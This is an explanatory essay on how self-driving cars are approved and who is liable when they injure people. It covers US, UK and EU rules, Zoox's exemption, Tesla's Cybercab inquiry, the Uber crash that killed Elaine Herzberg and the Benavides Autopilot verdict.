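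The rules are similar in Birmingham. The British government has to approve the vehicle and also authorise it as self-driving. A company that runs it with nobody in charge on board needs an operator's licence. Much of this system has not started yet.

In Austin, the manufacturer itself certifies that a self-driving car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA sets and which cover such things as brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA does not examine the car before sale. A manufacturer may not issue the certificate if it has reason to know that it is false or misleading, but NHTSA has to find the problem. None of the standards covers whether the software can drive, so a car that drove into floods could meet all of them. Since May 2026, Texas has also required a state authorisation, which rests largely on the company's own statements.

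San Francisco has the same federal rules, but California also requires permits for each stage of testing and deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission decides who may carry paying passengers. The state can withdraw these permits, but they can also come with requirements that make little sense for a particular car. For example, Zoox (2025) asked the commission to let it skip parts of a 19-point inspection that covers windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors and the adjustment of the front seat.

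Type approval is the better starting point for a machine that can injure people who never agreed to use it. But officials in Hamburg would still depend heavily on the company's analysis and test results for what they know about the car.

### Zoox asks for permission

Zoox has tried both American routes, self-certification and permission from the regulator. It first certified its taxi, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into that certification in 2023. In August 2025 the agency let Zoox demonstrate the cars on public roads, on conditions that included a ban on paid rides. Zoox also had to remove or cover every statement that the cars fully met federal standards, according to the Czech news report *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* from Centrum.cz.

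To charge fares, Zoox applied for a temporary exemption. It had to show that meeting the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. NHTSA published the application for comment. It received more than a hundred comments, with disability groups among the supporters and trade unions among the critics, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption, which excuses the car from parts of eight standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 a year.

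NHTSA's permission for Zoox comes with fairly strict conditions. Trained remote assistants must always be available, and the cars may not drive in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must report disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations every month. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, NHTSA can change or withdraw its permission, and Zoox must be able to stop the whole fleet if the agency identifies an imminent danger.

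However, NHTSA did not find that Zoox's software drives as safely as a person. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that there are "no performance requirements" for an automated system that replaces a human driver, and reports that the agency has no authority to demand a higher level of safety performance when it decides on an exemption. NHTSA could ask whether the taxi stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, which is a separate question from whether it brakes for a pedestrian at a crossing.

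The monthly reports partly make up for this by providing evidence about driving before anyone is hurt. NHTSA is also paying for a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first federal performance standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

### Tesla signs its own certificate

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began selling rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater that normally has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had no exemption from federal safety standards, but told NHTSA that the car met every standard that applied. The agency opened an inquiry the same day. The opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), puts the number of cars at about 1,000. It says the agency will consider how far Tesla's certification depended on its decision that some standards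 do not apply to the Cybercab.

The brake requirement is the hardest one for Tesla. The federal standard requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), NHTSA had already said publicly that a car without a foot control could not be certified. The agency sent Tesla 21 detailed requests for information. It asked, among other things, whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car and then removed them, which could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

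Tesla has a reasonable engineering argument that a foot control does nothing for safety in a car nobody is supposed to drive, and in June NHTSA itself proposed dropping the requirement for such cars. But the agency has stressed that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes changing them. Tesla could have applied for an exemption, as Zoox did. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that Tesla had a motive not to, because an exemption limits production and Elon Musk's plans depend on making Cybercabs by the millions.

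Tesla's answers were first due on 30 September. It submitted them by a later deadline of 30 October and asked NHTSA to treat them all as confidential. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of the response contained no information. The only substantial document outsiders could read was a 30-page guide for emergency crews, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. NHTSA's chief counsel can require a public version. By early November, the agency had not said that the car failed any standard.

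Some of the material may include trade secrets, but a one-line explanation of how a car without a pedal meets a rule about pedals probably isn't one. Zoox's exemption file, by contrast, includes its application, owner's manual and plans for emergency crews, though it also has confidential appendices. Zoox's request for an exemption gave the public a chance to read and object before the paid service began, whereas Tesla's customers were already riding when the questions were sent.

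The penalties for not answering are also modest for a company of Tesla's size. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven* reports that the fines can reach $27,874 a day, with a total cap of roughly $139 million when violations are connected. A single violation would take nearly 14 years to reach the cap.

### Congress and the crash reports

Congress has not passed a federal law to fill the gap. The House of Representatives received the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would set safety standards for automated cars, let manufacturers leave out manual controls and override state laws on the cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It would also require safety cases. A subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11, with every Democrat against it. The Democrats objected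 to overriding state safety powers before a federal system was ready, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*.

The bill would shift less of the burden than it seems to. According to Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a hearing on the draft that companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to the regulator. Writing a safety case may improve a car, but the regulator can't assess a case it never reads. If the law also stopped states from judging how well the cars drive, there might be no government check on them before release.

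A separate highway bill would require makers of driverless trucks to document that each truck is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. A House committee approved it in May, but the full House never voted on it. In *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, Land Line expected Congress to extend the existing highway law instead and leave negotiations to the next Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act would have to reintroduce it.

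NHTSA has also dropped a proposed voluntary national programme for overseeing automated cars. The agency concluded that few companies would join, and safety groups wanted a compulsory one.

That leaves crash reporting as the main federal duty that concerns the driving itself. Under a 2021 standing order, which the Trump administration loosened in 2025, companies must report serious crashes in which an automated system was in use, including any in which someone died, a pedestrian was struck or an airbag deployed. Such reports, along with videos, led NHTSA to open an investigation into Avride in May 2026 over crashes in Texas in which its cars changed lanes badly or failed to respond to vehicles and obstructions ahead. But a regulator that relies on these reports learns about dangers mostly after they have caused crashes.

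### What an injured pedestrian must prove

Suppose the driverless taxi hits the pedestrian at the crossing while the signal is in her favour, and breaks her leg. If a person had been driving, the pedestrian could sue for negligence. She would have to prove that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury, but she would not have to explain what went wrong in the driver's brain. A witness, a police report and the state of the traffic light might be enough.

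Someone injured in a driverless taxi crash has no driver to sue, so she may have to rely on product liability, the law on harm from defective products. In many American states she would have to show that the car's design was defective by pointing to a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the crash. If the design involves a neural network, she could need experts, the car's logs and perhaps details of the network's training. She can also sue the taxi company for negligence, for instance if it knew about the fault and kept the car in service, but she would need evidence of what the company knew.

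The cost of suing may keep a claim from reaching court. Suppose an injured person's claim is worth $60,000 and her lawyer would receive a third of it. If the software experts cost $200,000, no sensible lawyer will take the case. A robotaxi company may well pay anyway to avoid bad publicity, but it can offer less to someone who cannot afford to sue.

In their 2023 article *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman proposed that the law treat the automated system as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If a person who drove the same way would have been negligent, the computer driver would be negligent too, and the manufacturer would have to pay. The pedestrian would need to prove only that the taxi went through a red light and hit her, not why it did so.

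| Legal route | What the pedestrian must prove | Who pays | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by a human driver | Careless driving that caused her injury | The driver, usually through insurance | Witnesses and crash records |
| US product liability | A defect in the car that caused her injury | The manufacturer | Software experts and access to the company's data |
| Negligence by a computer driver (proposed) | Driving that would be careless in a human, and that caused her injury | The manufacturer | Much the same as for a human driver |
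| Britain's 2018 insurance law | That the car was driving itself and caused the accident | The car's insurer | Showing that the system was driving |

Manufacturers can object that this rule ignores the crashes their cars prevent. A company whose cars injure people at a fifth of the rate human drivers do might still have to pay for every mistake a careful person would have avoided. But a human driver with an excellent record also has to pay when she hits a pedestrian. A manufacturer with few crashes will face few claims, so the rule should be affordable if the cars are as safe as their makers say.

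Judging a computer driver by the standard for human drivers is sometimes too lenient. If a self-driving taxi's lidar detects a pedestrian on an unlit road where no human could have seen her, and the taxi hits her anyway, the computer driver might not count as negligent. Widen and Koopman would keep product liability available, so she could still try to prove a defect, though that is usually expensive.

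A new EU directive on product liability makes defects easier to prove. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult. The injured person still has to show that a defect is likely.

### Who answers in Britain

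Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a self-driving car injures someone while driving itself, its insurer must compensate them. An injured pedestrian does not have to show a defect or anyone's fault, though a court can reduce the payment if her own carelessness contributed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This is better for her than the computer-driver rule, because she is paid even if nobody was at fault, and any dispute about the software is between two companies that can afford it.

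The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles who answers to the state. It divides responsibility between three parties:

- The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the car drives. The authorities can fine it, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation.
- The licensed operator runs journeys on which nobody aboard is in charge. It answers for matters such as supervising the cars and dealing with breakdowns.
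- The user-in-charge is a person who sits in a position to drive a car that may hand back control. While the system is driving, prosecutors cannot charge her with dangerous driving or speeding because of what it does. She still answers for insurance and the condition of the car, and she must take over when the car properly asks her to.

The passenger in the taxi at the crossing is none of these and has no duty to watch the road. If the same software drove a private car on a motorway, its owner would be the user-in-charge and could read a book if the authorisation allowed it. If the car signalled her to take over, she would be responsible for the driving again once the time allowed had run out.

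These divisions only work if the company tells the truth, because the authorities rely heavily on what it tells them. The Act therefore makes it a crime for an authorised company or licensed operator to withhold information relevant to safety, or to give such information in a false or misleading form. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. A company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. The offence is aimed at omissions like the one that led to Cruise losing its California permits.

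Another offence is marketing a car in a way that is likely to make people think it can drive itself when it is not authorised to. This protects drivers of cars that only assist them, who keep nearly all of the legal responsibility.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The best-known case about who bears that burden began shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to supervise the system.

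The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
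| 1.5 | It classified her as unknown again, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and found that it could no longer steer round her |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier movement when predicting her path, so it kept failing to recognise that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

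The car's delay in the last second was also a design choice. False alarms had made it brake hard for nothing, so Uber's engineers programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency, giving the software time to check the danger or the supervisor time to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision by then, the car would only slow down gradually. The car gave Vasquez no warning during the wait. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

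With the 0.3-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier for the parked cars, the car would have stopped about 15 metres short of her if it had braked when the software first classified her as a bicycle. If it had braked 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 27 mph instead of 39 mph.

Vasquez had looked down for most of the six seconds before the impact. The NTSB found that a television programme had been streaming on her phone, and that she had spent about a third of the journey looking down. She said she had been watching the system's display. She looked up about a second before the impact, turned the wheel just before it and braked just after.

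The NTSB investigators concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. They also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its staff weakly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and its managers rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars. The investigators also cited Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's light oversight as factors.

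Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor decided that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The next year a grand jury charged Vasquez, the only person prosecuted, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez's position fits what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how people may blame a human operator for an accident even though the operator had limited control over the automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

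One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. When a control-room light went out, the operators thought a valve had closed. The dark light meant only that the system had signaled the valve to close, and the valve had stuck open. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the design that had misled them.

The idea doesn't excuse everything Vasquez did. Her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB thought an attentive supervisor could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had designed a car that relied on her for emergency braking, made her job monotonous, removed the colleague who might have noticed her lapses, and let the software give no warning for a second after it detected danger. Other supervisors would likely have lost concentration too, and punishing one of them does little to fix the system the next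 one works in.

This matters for every car with a level 2 system, because the ordinary driver has the same job without the training. Covington notes that in March 2026 the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes involving such systems and blamed drivers who had relied on them too much. The agency also recommended federal safety rules for the systems themselves, and fixing those systems could help other drivers too.

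### The Benavides verdict

A civil jury can divide the blame for a crash, as one did in Miami in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

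Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored their attention poorly and encouraged them to expect too much of it.

The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The jury put the harm at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

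The verdict shows that a driver's fault does not automatically clear the manufacturer. It is weaker evidence that product liability works for ordinary victims. The trial came more than six years after the crash, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had to hire an expert to recover data that Tesla said it could not find, using the car's computer. Lawyers can afford such work when a death could bring an award of hundreds of millions of dollars, but not when the injury is a broken leg.

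### Does telling drivers the limits help?

Tesla and other manufacturers tell drivers to stay attentive, and they rely on those warnings in court. The warnings would be a better defence if they produced calibrated trust, meaning that drivers let the system work where it is reliable and take over where it isn't.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of explaining a system's limits. Of the 56 drivers recruited for *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, 48 completed the experiment in a simulator at the University of Warwick. Each sat in the front passenger seat of a self-driving car with an emergency stop button and took two rides of about ten minutes. Each ride included five dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian suddenly changing direction or fog hiding the traffic lights. One version of the car could handle one of the five, and the other could handle four.

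Before the second ride, 33 participants heard an explanation of what the car could not do and why. They were told, for instance, that a cheap camera has trouble in fog and that the software might fail to determine who has priority at a roundabout. The other 15, the control group, heard nothing about the car's abilities. After each ride, all participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100.

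| | Weak system (21 people) | Strong system (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the explanation | 32.4 | 54.2 |
| Trust after the explanation | 65.4 | 70.5 |
| Unnecessary stops before | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| Unnecessary stops after | 2.67 | 1.36 |

Trust rose in both groups that received an explanation, but did not change significantly between rides in the control group. Khastgir and colleagues take this as support for what they call informed safety, in which drivers know a system's limits and adjust their trust accordingly. But the explanation appears to have made trust less well calibrated, because it doubled people's trust in a car that would fail in four out of five dangerous situations, leaving it almost level with their trust in a much better car.

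The wording of the scale may explain some of this. The experimenters defined trust in the system as confidence that it "does what it says on the box". A bad car can earn that trust by failing exactly as described, so a high score may mean that people found the car predictable rather than safe.

The participants' behaviour is more encouraging. In the weak car they made more than five times as many unnecessary stops after the explanation, so they did not treat it as safe. Caution also made sense under the scoring rules, which took away 200 points for an unnecessary stop and 10,000 for a crash, and gave 200 for a necessary stop. Under those rules, stopping gives a better expected score whenever the chance of a crash is above about 2 per cent. People can give a car higher trust scores and still stop it more often if they believe what they have heard about its faults.

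The experiment is still little evidence of how a driver behaves on her way home from work. The participants held a stop button, had just heard about the car's weaknesses and met a danger every two minutes. A real driver may have read the manual a year ago and gone thousands of miles without a serious error by the car. Her problem is more likely to be boredom than ignorance, and explaining the car's weaknesses does not cure boredom. Vasquez, for example, looked down even though she knew she was supervising an experimental system.

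Telling the driver about a condition in which the system fails can justify leaving the burden with her if she can recognise that condition in advance. If the manufacturer warns in the manual that the system fails in fog, she can switch it off when fog appears. If she keeps it on and hits someone, much of the blame is fairly hers. The manufacturer must still answer for letting the system run in fog if the car could have detected the fog and prevented the system's use.

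A warning that the software sometimes misclassifies people does not help her in the same way, because she still wouldn't know when it will happen. She would have to watch every pedestrian as closely as if she were driving, and then notice within a second or two that the car was not going to brake. For cars that let people look away, Widen and Koopman propose that drivers get at least ten seconds after a request to take over before the law can blame them for a crash. At 45 mph, the car travels about 200 metres in that time. If a car cannot give that much warning, its manufacturer would be responsible for the driving.
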